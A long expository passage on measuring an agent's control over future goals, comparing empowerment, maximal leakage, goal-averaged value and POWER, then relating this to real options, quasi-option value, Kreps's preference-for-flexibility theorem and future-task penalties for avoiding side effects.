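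The logarithm of this sum is known in information theory as *maximal leakage*, which is different from Shannon's channel capacity. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, use it to measure how much a spy can learn from a side channel, such as the timing of someone's keystrokes. They define it as the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the output can multiply the chance of correctly guessing anything that depends on the input, and they prove that this equals the logarithm of the sum above. The agent's problem mirrors the spy's, since the spy sees an outcome and names the most likely input, while the agent is given an outcome and chooses the input that makes it most likely.

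Issa and his co-authors also prove that maximal leakage is at least as large as Shannon capacity and can be strictly larger. The two measures can also rank states differently. Suppose one state has two actions, each of which leads with certainty to a different outcome. The sum is 2 and empowerment is 1 bit. A second state has three actions, each aimed at a different one of three other outcomes. Each action hits its target with probability 0.7 and lands on each of the other two with probability 0.15. The sum is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, but empowerment is only 0.40 bits. If the goal is equally likely to be any of these five outcomes, the agent succeeds 42 percent of the time from the noisy state and 40 percent of the time from the reliable one. An empowerment maximizer would still choose the reliable state.

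The noisy state gives the better chance of success whenever its hit rate is above two thirds, but it has more empowerment only when its hit rate is above about 0.90. For every hit rate in between, the two measures rank the states in opposite orders, so the reversal does not depend on a special choice of numbers.

This is because Shannon capacity, as Issa and colleagues explain, concerns messages that a receiver can reconstruct reliably, which a sender achieves by using the channel many times and correcting errors. An agent making one delivery can't average out its errors. A 70 percent chance of arriving is worth 70 percent of the reward to it, even if an observer couldn't tell from the result where it was trying to go.

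*The Geometry of Empowerment* contains a similar pair of states, with a hit rate of 23/30 in the noisy one. Instead of setting a single goal, it draws a random reward for each outcome from a normal distribution and lets the agent pick the best action for those rewards. The noisy state gives a higher average reward than the reliable state, 0.95 against 0.80, although it has less empowerment, 0.57 bits against 1 bit. Part of the difference in reward arises because the reward distribution has a variance of 3 in the world with three outcomes and 2 in the world with two. With equal variance, the reliable state would be slightly ahead, at 0.56 to 0.55. The noisy state would still give the higher average reward if its hit rate were above 7/9 (0.78), so average reward and empowerment can still rank the states differently, but over a narrower range of hit rates.

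The paper also proves that a state's average reward under such a prior is at least its empowerment in nats divided by about 2. This guarantees an average reward of at least 0.34 for the reliable state above and 0.20 for the noisy one, but the noisy state has the larger average reward. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) has an earlier bound of this type for machines that help people. It assumes, among other things, that the person chooses better actions more often but not always, and it shows that effective empowerment over a long enough horizon gives a lower bound on the square of the person's average reward. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) adapts that argument to language models, assuming that the reward function is uniform over states. These results show that high empowerment guarantees some ability to pursue a random goal, but not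 that more empowerment means more ability.

Some researchers deliberately favor reliability. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) lists requirements for a measure of a person's power over a set of goals. If the person can attain any one of *k* goals with certainty, power must equal log₂ *k*, as in the deterministic formula. Power must also rise when some ability moves from a hard goal to an easier one. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) favors reliability by applying an exponent ζ greater than 1 to each success probability before taking the logarithm. With ζ = 2, the total for the three-outcome state above falls from 2.1 to 1.47, below that of the reliable state. Choosing such a measure is a judgment about what is good for people. An agent that only wants to maximize its own chance of reaching a random goal should use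 ζ = 1.

Noise also matters because the usual definition of empowerment fixes the whole action sequence in advance. Suppose an agent is one cell west of its goal with two steps left, and each move east fails one time in ten. The best fixed sequence is to move east and then stay, which succeeds with probability 0.90. An agent that can check its position after the first step and try again if the move failed succeeds with probability 0.99. Salge and colleagues call these the open-loop and closed-loop versions and note that feedback can increase empowerment. The closed-loop version is the relevant one for an agent that keeps observing its position after learning its goal.

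### How far away the goals are

Even when outcomes are certain, a fixed deadline is a strong assumption. An agent whose reward shrinks with time benefits from being near many possible goals as well as being able to reach them. For example, suppose an agent on a line of five cells can move left, move right or stay, each cell is equally likely to be the goal, and the discount factor is 0.9. The table gives the goal-averaged value of each kind of cell and its empowerment over one to four steps.

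| Cell | Average distance to the goal | Goal-averaged value | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1.2 | 0.884 | 1.58 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Next to the middle | 1.4 | 0.868 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| End | 2.0 | 0.819 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.32 |

The agent can reach every cell from every other, so with enough time all cells are equal in reach, but the middle is still the best place to wait. The middle cell has strictly higher empowerment than every other cell only at a horizon of two steps. At one step it ties with its neighbors, and at four steps all five cells tie.

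For deterministic worlds in which the agent can stay put, there is an exact link between the two quantities. A goal at distance *d* is worth γ to the power *d*, and this equals the sum of (1 − γ)γⁿ over all horizons *n* from *d* upward. Adding up over the goals gives

$$\bar V(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{n}\,2^{\mathcal{E}_n(s)}$$

Goal-averaged value is thus a weighted average of the number of states within reach at each horizon. The weight on a horizon is the probability that a random deadline falls there, given a chance of 1 − γ at each step. Empowerment at a single horizon captures one term of this average. For the middle cell, the numbers of reachable cells are 1, 3, 5, 5 and so on, and the formula gives 0.884. If one state has at least as many cells within reach as another at every horizon, its goal-averaged value is at least as high for any discount factor.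 If it has more at some horizons and fewer at others, the ranking can depend on γ.

The same formula gives the best move from cell 7 of the eleven-cell grid, which lies between the doorway and the dead end. If the agent will learn its goal one step later, and all cells are equally likely to be the goal, moving west gives a goal-averaged value of 0.845, staying gives 0.794, and moving east gives 0.731. The agent should go west, as an empowerment maximizer with a short horizon would. At a horizon of five steps, all eleven cells have equal empowerment, so the empowerment maximizer has no reason to move.

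### The best guess for an unknown goal

Empowerment tends to be high in central states. In the ten-by-ten maze where Klyubin and his co-authors first computed it, cells with high five-step empowerment were on average closer to all other cells. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv later found a similar correlation in a gridworld with a pushable box and in random networks where a few points have very many links. They used closeness centrality, a measure from graph theory of how near a point is to all the others.

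*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) uses this finding to explain why empowerment leads to sensible behavior. In a maze where any cell could be the goal, maximizing empowerment places the agent approximately where the expected distance to a random goal is smallest, so that position is "the best guess" for an agent that wants to take as few steps as possible. The paper gives the example of a goalkeeper facing a penalty kick who knows nothing about the kicker and stands in the middle of the goal.

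Empowerment tracks goal-averaged value only approximately. Suppose that from state A an agent can reach 10 other states in one step and the remaining 89 in ten steps, while from state B it can reach only 4 in one step but the remaining 95 in three. One-step empowerment is 3.46 bits for A and 2.32 for B, yet with γ = 0.9 the goal-averaged value is 0.41 for A and 0.74 for B. The number of states within one step is a good guide to how quickly the agent can reach the rest only if the environment is similarly connected everywhere. Salge and colleagues wrote in their survey that nobody had characterized the worlds in which the correlation holds.

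Jung and his co-authors describe three limits of empowerment. It doesn't help an agent whose task is an arbitrary target, such as holding a pole at an oblique angle. If actions carry different penalties in different states, the agent needs the full method of working backward from rewards. An agent can also miss a gateway, a place that gives access to otherwise unreachable parts of the world, if the gateway lies beyond the agent's horizon. Their example is a taxi that can pick up and drop off a passenger on a five-by-five grid. Three-step empowerment rises at the passenger's location and up to two steps away, because the pick-up action offers a new way to change the world. Farther out, the passenger has no effect on empowerment.

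*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) proves a general link between empowerment and centrality, but in a different sense of centrality. Each way of behaving from a given state produces a probability distribution over future states. The center is the single distribution that is as close as possible to all of these, with distance measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The state's empowerment equals the distance from this center to the farthest distribution. A state therefore has high empowerment when the agent's possible futures spread widely around their center, which is different from having a short average trip to a goal.

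The paper's grid experiments show how the two notions can differ. In one grid, a key at the top of a hallway opens closed areas, and the empowerment-maximizing agent fetches the key before walking to the center. In an eight-by-eight grid with a wall across it, the most empowered cells are at the gap in the wall when γ is 0.95. Lowering γ to 0.5 shortens the horizon, and the middles of the two halves are then also highly empowered.

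### Which states are within reach

So far every state has been equally likely to be the goal. With a general goal prior *P* and certain outcomes, the chance of success by a deadline is the total prior probability of the reachable states:

$$\Pr(\text{success}\mid s)=\sum_{g\in\mathcal{R}_n(s)}P(g)$$

Empowerment depends only on how many states the agent can reach. Suppose it can reach three, two with a prior probability of 0.05 each of being its goal and a third with 0.6. Its chance of success is 0.7. Replacing the third state with one that has a probability of 0.01 lowers that chance to 0.11 but leaves empowerment at 1.58 bits. A state from which the agent can reach only its most likely goal can therefore be better than one from which it can reach many unlikely ones.

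If the agent can reach from one state everything that it can reach from another, and more, then the first state has more empowerment and at least as good a chance of success under every prior. This holds only for success by a deadline. With discounting, an agent that is sure enough of goal A should still prefer the room to the hub.

Random rewards lead to the same conclusion. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, the guaranteed average reward shrinks when the prior makes some patterns of reward vary less than others, and falls to zero if some pattern never varies. In the extreme case, an agent can choose among outcomes whose rewards are always equal. Its empowerment grows without limit as the number of outcomes grows, but being able to choose doesn't increase its reward.

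Continuous spaces produce a less artificial version of this problem. An agent that can place itself precisely at any of 1,000 points within one centimeter has almost 10 bits of empowerment, while an agent that can go to either of two towns has 1 bit. If the reward changes only gradually with position, the first agent gains almost nothing from learning its goal, while the second may gain a lot. The paper proves that empowerment can be infinite in a continuous space while the rewards of all available behaviors differ by an arbitrarily small amount. The equivalence with reachable states assumed that a near miss is as bad as any other miss, which is often false for physical goals.

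### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

POWER reflects the prior, distance and noise because it is built from optimal values. When every state has the same average reward, it ranks states exactly as goal-averaged value does. In an appendix to their paper on power-seeking, Turner and colleagues describe small worlds in which empowerment misrepresents an agent's control and POWER does not.

In one of these worlds, empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is even or odd. The simplest case is a junction with two side rooms, where the agent has to leave every place it enters and both side rooms lead straight back to the junction. Starting from the junction, the agent can be in either side room after an odd number of steps, which gives 1 bit of empowerment, but must be at the junction after an even number, which gives 0 bits. Empowerment keeps alternating between these values as the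 horizon grows, whereas POWER approaches a limit as the agent becomes more patient. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the junction's POWER approaches 0.58, the average of the expected rewards of the better side room (2/3) and the junction (1/2).

The second disagreement concerns the states an agent passes through. In one world, the agent chooses between two middle rooms, each of which leads to its own final room. In another, each middle room leads to both final rooms. In both worlds, the agent has two possible locations after one step and two after two steps, so empowerment is the same at every horizon. But in the second world the agent can choose its middle and final rooms independently, so it can achieve all four goals that specify one of each, compared with two in the first. With random rewards as before and γ = 0.9, POWER is 0.667 in the second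 world and 0.651 in the first.

Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring the agent's influence on the whole path instead of the final state could repair empowerment. The two worlds would then have 2 bits and 1 bit of empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* takes this approach and also lets the agent react as it goes. But Salge and colleagues point out that if an agent can sense every action it has taken, every action sequence counts as a different result, so all states have the same empowerment.

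Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, conjectures a lower bound on POWER based on empowerment, but the bound can be loose. The reasoning is that an agent can always head for the best state it can reach in *t* steps, collect that reward once, and get an average reward the rest of the time. For cell 5 of the eleven-cell grid, with random rewards and γ = 0.9, the bound guarantees at most 0.54, barely above the 0.5 of a state with no options. The cell's actual POWER is at least 0.83, since the agent can move to the best of five cells in one step and stay there.

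POWER and empowerment also share a weakness, because both assume the agent can find the right action. Turner and colleagues imagine an agent with an astronomical number of actions that can wait in either of two rooms. In the left-hand room, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. In the right-hand room, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. The right-hand room has more empowerment (1.58 bits against 1) and, for a patient agent with random rewards, more POWER (3/4 against 2/3). But an agent that learns by trial and error would almost never find the two rare actions. For that agent the right-hand room has an average value of 1/2, so it should wait in the left-hand room. Turner and colleagues propose averaging the value of the policies the agent would actually follow for each reward function, rather than the optimal ones.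 By this measure, an agent should keep within reach the states it knows how to get to.

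## What waiting is worth: real options and preference for flexibility

Economists have two theories about keeping options open. Real options theory starts with a firm's uncertainty about the future and works out when the firm should wait. The theory of preference for flexibility goes in the other direction, from a person's liking for more choices to the kind of uncertainty that would explain it.

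### The factory that can wait

A *real option* is an opportunity to choose when to invest in something physical, such as a factory or an oil field. The name comes from financial options, which give their holder the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a set price. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), which popularized the theory, gives the example of a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 this year. Next year the price will go to 300 or 100, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent, so a permanent yearly income starting next year is worth ten times its yearly amount today.

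If the firm builds now, it earns 200 this year and an average of 200 in every later year. The later earnings are worth 2,000 today, so after the cost of 1,600 the net present value is 600. The usual business-school rule is to invest whenever net present value is positive, so by that rule the firm should build.

If the firm waits a year, it can build only if the price has risen. In that case, the income is worth 3,000 today, and a payment of 1,600 next year is worth 1,455 today, which leaves 1,545. The price rises half the time, so waiting is worth 773. The option value is 773 minus 600, or 173.

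| Next year's price | Build now | Wait a year | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,600 | 1,545 | −55 |
| 100 | −400 | 0 | 400 |
| Average | 600 | 773 | 173 |

If the price rises, waiting costs the firm 55, because it misses this year's 200 in sales and saves only 145 in interest. If the price falls, waiting saves it from a loss of 400. Pindyck (2005), in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, explains that the net-present-value rule gives the wrong answer here because it compares building today with never building and leaves out the option of building next year.

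### Taking the conditions away

Waiting pays in this example because the price is uncertain, the firm cannot get its money back, and it learns the price before it has to choose. If any one of these conditions fails, building now is better.

| What changes | Build now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 773 |
| The price is certain to stay at 200 | 600 | 545 |
| The firm can return the factory next year for the full 1,600 | 827 | 773 |
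| The firm must commit itself before seeing next year's price | 600 | 545 |

In the last three rows, building now is worth 55 more than waiting, which is the cost of a year's delay. The firm that can return the factory if the price falls loses nothing by building early. The firm in the last row can choose when to build but learns nothing by waiting. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) compares this case with the original example and gives the same figure of 545.

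Waiting can be worthwhile even when an investment is partly reversible. If the firm could sell the factory next year for at least 1,480, it should build now. At any lower resale price, a loss of more than 7.5 percent, it should wait a year. Pindyck argues that most industrial investments lose far more than that in bad times. A company can sell a steel mill to another steel company, but if steel prices have fallen, the mill is worth less to the buyer too.

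Sometimes a firm cannot wait, perhaps because a patent is about to expire or a competitor is about to take a market with room for only one firm. It should then build if the net present value is positive, no matter how uncertain the price is.

Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) uses the same factory example with every sum of money halved. With sums converted to the scale used here, its results imply that the firm should build now rather than wait if the factory costs less than about 1,283 or if the probability of the high price is above 0.88. Similarly, the agent choosing between the one-way room and the hub should commit once it is more than 90 percent sure of its goal.

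### Why only bad news counts

In 1983 Ben Bernanke described the bad news principle, which holds that possible good news has no bearing on whether to invest now or wait. If the high price in the factory example were 400 instead of 300, building now would be worth 1,100 and waiting 1,273, so the gain from waiting would still be 173. If instead the low price were 50, building now would be worth 350 and waiting 773, and the gain would rise to 423. The firm ends up with a factory in the good case whether it builds now or waits, so raising the high price adds the same amount to the value of both choices. The choices lead to different outcomes only in the bad case, when the firm that waited does not build.

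An agent deciding whether to commit to its most likely goal is in the same position. Whether it should wait depends on which goals it would lose by committing and how much they would be worth.

The principle applies to the choice between acting now and acting later. When the choice is between waiting and giving up altogether, good news is what matters. If the factory cost 2,400, building it today would lose 200, but the opportunity to build next year would be worth 409, entirely because the price might rise.

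### When the news never stops coming

In the example a single year settles everything. In the more realistic version that Pindyck describes, the value of a finished factory drifts randomly from day to day, and the owner never learns its future value for certain. The owner should then build only when the value passes a threshold above the cost *I*. If the factory's yearly income is the same percentage of its value as the interest rate *r*, the threshold is

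$$V^*=\frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\,I,\qquad \beta=\frac12+\sqrt{\frac14+\frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}$$

where σ measures how much the factory's value typically changes in a year. With interest at 4 percent and σ at 20 percent, β is 2, so a factory that costs $100 million is worth building only once its value reaches $200 million. With σ at 30 percent the threshold is about $276 million. (Pindyck's text gives 272, but his formula gives 276.) The ordinary rule would have the owner build at $100 million in both cases.

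These results hold even if the owner does not dislike risk. A firm that cares only about average profit has the same reason to wait, so an agent may keep its options open without being averse to risk.

The income that the owner forgoes by not building discourages waiting, as discounting did for the agent waiting for its goal. If the finished factory yielded no income, the owner would never build, because waiting would be free. If the income were extremely high, the owner would lose so much by waiting that the ordinary rule would be right again.

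More uncertainty makes options more valuable and their owners slower to use them. Pindyck gives the example of oil companies in the mid-1980s. As oil prices became harder to predict, the companies paid more than ever for the right to drill offshore but spent less on developing their fields.

### Quasi-option value

Environmental economists had a similar idea twenty years before Dixit and Pindyck's book. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) is about decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wilderness, and Claude Henry studied the same kind of decision that year. In the standard example, someone who clears a forest for farming cannot get it back, but someone who leaves it standing can clear it later, after finding out what it is worth.

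Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets the model out in two periods. Let *D* be the second-period benefit of developed land and *N* the second-period benefit of natural land, both uncertain in the first period. For land that is still natural when the second period begins, the *quasi-option value* is

$$\text{QOV}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(D,N)\big]-\max\big(\mathbb{E}[D],\,\mathbb{E}[N]\big)$$

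In the left-hand term the owner learns *D* and *N* and then picks the larger, while in the right-hand term the owner has to pick using their averages. The difference is never negative, because an owner who has learned the values can still make the choice that looked best on average. The delayed-specification theorem has the same gap, with goals in place of land values. At even odds the hub's quasi-option value is 0.729 − 0.365, or 0.364.

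For the factory, the quasi-option value is 227 (773 − 545, using unrounded figures). It is larger than the option value of 173 because it leaves out the cost of delay. Fisher argued in 1997 that the two concepts were equivalent, but later work showed that they differ. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) explains that quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's option value measures how much someone who expects to learn gains by waiting.

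Confusing the two can lead to the wrong decision. If the factory cost 1,200, building now would be worth 1,000 and waiting 955, so the firm should build even though the quasi-option value is positive, at 45. The correct rule, given by Traeger, is to act now only if the net present value exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of going ahead next year without new information. In the original example, the net present value of 600 is less than 227 + 545, so the firm should wait.

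It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, reports that a study of Costa Rican forests found a case for extra conservation, but that other questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world, mattered considerably more. A survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa found a much larger value. It estimated that respondents would want over 75 percent of what they would pay for the cleanup in return for giving up a year in which they could learn more. The question was hypothetical and the sample small, so the survey shows that people see some value in waiting for information but is weak evidence of how much.

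### When better information favors committing

Arrow and Fisher concluded that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for the reversible choice. Their argument depends on development leaving nothing further to decide, so that news about a forest, for example, can help its owner only if the forest hasn't been cleared. But many first choices leave some later decision open, and then news can be useful whichever choice was made.

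Suppose a courier has a parcel for address A or address B, with even odds, and earns 1 for delivering it correctly. A bicycle can reach both addresses. A van costs 0.1 more and can also reach a depot that accepts any parcel and pays 0.8. If the courier will never learn the address, the bicycle is worth 0.5 and the van 0.7, since the van can go to the depot. If the courier will learn the address on the way, the bicycle is worth 1 and the van 0.9. A courier who will learn the address should therefore choose the vehicle with fewer options, because the depot is useful only if the address stays unknown.

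Larry Epstein found the general condition in 1980. It depends on how the gain from committing a little further now varies with the probabilities one will later hold. Better information favors committing less if this gain is concave, meaning that its average over different beliefs is never above its value at the average belief, and committing more if it is convex. If it is neither, the effect can go either way. In Arrow and Fisher's model, the value of developed land is a plain average over the possible states, while the value of natural land is convex because the owner can still choose. The gain from developing is the first value minus the second, so it is concave, and better information favors leaving the forest alone. The courier's gain from taking the bicycle is lowest at even odds and rises toward certainty in both directions, so it isn't concave.

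In the room-and-hub world, the room leaves no choice, so an agent that expects better information always has more reason to go to the hub. This need not hold in richer worlds. Similarly, Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about quasi-option value need modifying when one can develop land to any degree instead of only fully or not at all.

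The direction of the effect also depends on where the information comes from. Arrow and Fisher assumed that news arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". A firm running a research program, however, may learn what the program will cost only by spending money on it, and Pindyck notes that this is a reason to start early. If firms can learn from their competitors' attempts, each has a reason to let the others go first, so they may all wait.

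The OECD chapter discusses another difficulty, which arises in climate policy. Delaying emissions cuts avoids irrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Advice to keep options open does not settle such a case, because each course closes off some options.

### Kreps's theorem

In all these models the uncertainty comes first and the taste for options follows from it. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, reasons the other way. He considers a person who chooses a menu now and will pick one item from it later, and he assumes that an observer sees only how she ranks the menus. Her ranking covers all menus, contains no cycles, and satisfies two axioms:

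1. A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu that it contains.
2. If adding the items in menu B to menu A does not improve A, then adding them to A combined with any third menu does not improve that combination either.

Kreps proves that a ranking of menus from a finite set of items meets these requirements if and only if some finite set *S* of possible future tastes, and some utility *U*(*x*, *s*) of each item *x* under each taste *s*, reproduce the ranking through the formula

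$$V(A)=\sum_{s\in S}\ \max_{x\in A}\,U(x,s)$$

The person learns her taste before she chooses from the menu. She therefore values the menu by finding the best item for each taste she might have and adding up the values of those items. The maximum is inside the sum, as in the left-hand term of quasi-option value.

Suppose the items are pizza, pasta and salad, and she may turn out to be very hungry or not. Pizza is worth 3 to her if she is very hungry and 0 if not. Pasta is worth 2 if she is very hungry and 1 if not, and salad 0 and 2.

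| Menu | Best item if hungry | Best item if not hungry | Value of menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Pasta | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Salad | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pizza, pasta | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Pasta, salad | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pizza, salad | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 5 |

She ranks the menu with pizza and salad above pizza alone and above salad alone. Someone with one fixed ranking of dishes would never do this, because to her a menu would be exactly as good as its best dish. The table also illustrates the second axiom. Pasta improves a menu that has only pizza but adds nothing to one that already has pizza and salad. The reverse cannot happen, because if pasta adds nothing to pizza alone, then pizza is at least as good as pasta under every taste, and adding salad to the menu doesn't change that.

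The surprising half of the theorem is that the axioms always suffice. One way to prove it is to build the tastes out of the ranking:

1. Call a menu full if adding any missing item would make it strictly better. By the second axiom, every menu is as good as the full menu that one gets by adding all the items that do not improve it.
2. For each full menu, invent a taste under which the items on it are worth nothing and all other items are worth some fixed amount. A menu then misses out on this amount exactly when it lies inside that full menu.
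3. Set the amounts one at a time, from the best full menu to the worst, so that worse menus miss out on more in total. This always works because a full menu that contains another full menu is strictly better than it.

The invented tastes need not resemble any the person expects to have, so Kreps concludes only that she behaves *as if* she were uncertain about her future tastes.

### How likely, or how important?

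Even if we take the tastes literally, we cannot infer their probabilities from the ranking. In the table, pizza contributes 3 under the hungry taste. She might think she has an even chance of being hungry and value pizza at 6 in that case, or think the chance is one in ten and value it at 30. Every menu has the same value either way, so her choices between menus cannot show which she believes.

For the same reason, an agent that goes to the hub may think that goal B is fairly likely, or that it is unlikely but very important. With γ at 0.9, an agent that is 99 percent sure its goal is A should still go to the hub if B, when it is the goal, is worth more than 11 times as much as A.

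Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, separates probability from importance by adding an event that everyone can observe. In his example, a retailer signs a supply contract today and places her order tomorrow. Only she will learn whether demand is high or low, but everyone will see whether consumer confidence is high or low, so the contract can make her menu of possible orders depend on consumer confidence.

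Suppose the two levels of confidence are equally likely. Each menu includes a lottery between a large order and a small one, and the retailer would pick this lottery only if demand turned out high. Suppose she is indifferent between a contract that raises the chance of the large order by 5 percentage points when confidence is high and one that raises it by 15 points when confidence is low. Under high demand, each point is worth the same to her at either confidence level, so that value cancels out and high demand must be three times as likely when confidence is high as when it is low. If a similar comparison shows that low demand is a third as likely when confidence is high, then high demand must have a probability of 0.75 when confidence is high and 0.25 when it is low.

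Sadowski proves that this method succeeds if and only if the observable event shifts the agent's beliefs in as many independent ways as there are tastes she considers possible. It would fail, for example, if confidence carried no information about demand. The method also needs lotteries. In Nehring (1999), *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework*, menus depend on observable events but contain only plain items, and Sadowski points out that beliefs and tastes then cannot be separated. Krishna and Sadowski (2010), in *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, separate them differently, using choices over many periods.

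Sadowski's method assumes that confidence changes how likely each level of demand is but not how much an order is worth to her once demand is known. He proves that her choices between contracts can never contradict this assumption. But he concedes that her true valuations might vary with confidence, in which case the calculated probabilities would not match her beliefs.

### Other reasons to like or dislike a long menu

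A person may also rank menus as Kreps describes without weighing her possible tastes at all. Gorno and Natenzon (2018), in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that whenever larger menus are at least as good as the smaller menus they contain, the ranking fits

$$V(A)=\min_{s\in S}\ \max_{x\in A}\,U(x,s)$$

This chooser expects to have whichever taste her menu satisfies least. The formula always works because we can construct a taste for each menu B under which every item in B is worth V(B) and every other item is worth as much as the best menu. Under that taste, menu A is worth V(B) if B contains A, and at least V(A) otherwise. Any menu that contains A is at least as good as A, so A is never worth less than V(A) under these tastes, and it is worth exactly V(A) when B is A. The lowest value is therefore V(A).

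The preferences in the table fit this formula as well as Kreps's, so we cannot tell from her ranking of menus whether she averages over her future tastes or fears the worst. The pessimistic formula also fits people who violate Kreps's second axiom, such as someone who sees no value in adding pasta to a menu of pizza alone but does see value in adding it to a menu of pizza and salad. Kraus and Sagi offer another explanation, that a person wants flexibility because she cannot completely rank her future decisions.

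Longer menus are not always better. *Dynamic choice*, a set of lecture slides, compares three restaurants. One serves pizza, pasta and salad, another only pizza and pasta, and the third only salad. A customer unsure of her appetite has reason to choose the full menu. A customer who wants to eat salad but knows that pizza will tempt her has reason to choose the salad-only restaurant. A customer who prefers the unhealthy food and doesn't want to regret eating it might avoid the restaurants that serve salad.

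Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer formalized temptation in 2001. Their chooser has a utility *u* for what she wants on reflection and a utility *v* for what tempts her, and she values a menu at

$$U(A)=\max_{x\in A}\big[u(x)+v(x)\big]-\max_{y\in A}v(y)$$

Suppose salad has *u* = 3 and *v* = 0, and pizza has *u* = 0 and *v* = 2. A menu with only salad is worth 3, and a menu with only pizza is worth 0. The menu with both is worth 3 − 2 = 1, because she eats the salad but resisting the pizza lowers the menu's value by 2. If the pizza's *v* were 4, she would give in, and the menu with both would be worth 0, the same as pizza alone.

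Gul and Pesendorfer replace Kreps's first axiom with one requiring that two menus combined always rank between the two taken separately. A chooser who satisfies this axiom never ranks pizza and salad together above both pizza alone and salad alone, which is the pattern that Kreps's theorem explains by uncertain tastes. But someone who is both unsure of her appetite and prone to temptation might choose the salad restaurant, and an observer would be wrong to infer that she was certain about what she wanted.

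### Inferring uncertainty from a taste for options

Suppose an agent keeps both A and B available when it could have had either one alone on the same terms. The choice is uninformative if the agent is merely no worse off with both, because an agent that knows it wants A is also no worse off with both than with A alone. But a strict preference for having both, over A alone and over B alone, rules out an agent that has a single known ranking and cares only about what it ends up with.

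An observer cannot tell from a preference for flexibility what the agent is uncertain about. The owner of the widget factory knows that the goal is profit and is uncertain only about the price, yet keeps options open just as an agent with an unknown goal would. The observer also cannot tell how likely the agent thinks each possibility is, unless the observer can vary something that changes the agent's beliefs but not its values.

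Prompt commitment is also not a sign that an agent is certain of its goal. In the room-and-hub world, an agent that will never learn its goal enters the room just as an agent that knows its goal is A does.

An observer can change when an agent learns its goal to test whether goal uncertainty explains its detours. If it does, telling the agent its goal in advance should end the detours, and so should convincing it that it will never find out. If the agent still takes detours to keep extra options open in both cases, it must want those options for some other reason.

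## A known task now and an unknown task next

An agent that learns its goal should stop taking detours to keep its options open only if no other task follows. A courier may know where this parcel goes but not where the next one goes, and will start the second delivery wherever the first one ends. Most people and many machines work this way, doing one task after another in a world that nobody resets in between.

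An agent that knows its present task but not its next one has to weigh the present task against the state it leaves the world in. It has a choice only if the present task leaves it some freedom. If the task is to stand in cell 8 of the small grid, every route ends in the same state, so the next task does not affect the choice of route unless it arrives before the agent gets there. If the task is to clear a table, the dishes can end up in many places, some more convenient for the next task than others.

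### The future-task reward

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, define a side effect by the later tasks that it would spoil. A broken vase matters, on their account, because somebody may later want to put flowers in it. They therefore treat the current task as the first of two, where the second is unknown and starts from the state in which the first ends. While the agent works on the current task, it also earns an auxiliary reward, computed as follows:

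1. Draw a possible next goal at random. Krakovna and colleagues make every state of the world equally likely.
2. Find the optimal value of the present state for that goal, which is 0 if the agent cannot get there.
3. Average over all goals. This is the goal-averaged value V̄(*s*).
4. Multiply by the chance *D*(*s*) that the current task ends now. It is 1 in a terminal state and 1 − γ elsewhere.
5. Multiply by a weight β, the importance of future tasks relative to the current one.

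$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\,\bar V(s)$$

Apart from the weight, this is roughly a special case of the substitute reward for a constant chance of learning the goal, in which the known task's reward replaces the average reward.

Suppose γ is 0.9, and V̄ is 0.5 while a vase is whole and 0.25 once it is broken. The direct route to the goal takes four steps and breaks the vase at the second, while the route around the vase takes six. Going around delays the task's reward of 1, which reduces the agent's return by 0.9⁴ − 0.9⁶, or about 0.125. Breaking the vase reduces it by β × 0.9² × 0.25, or about 0.20β. The agent therefore spares the vase if β is above about 0.62.

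But β can also be too large. If the task is to make an omelette, and cracking the eggs lowers V̄ by 0.05, the agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing and a penalty of 0.05β. When β is above 20, the agent would never make the omelette. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest one that still let the agent complete its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) modifies attainable utility preservation, the related method that Turner and colleagues tested, by replacing its fixed weight with one that the system adjusts as it runs.

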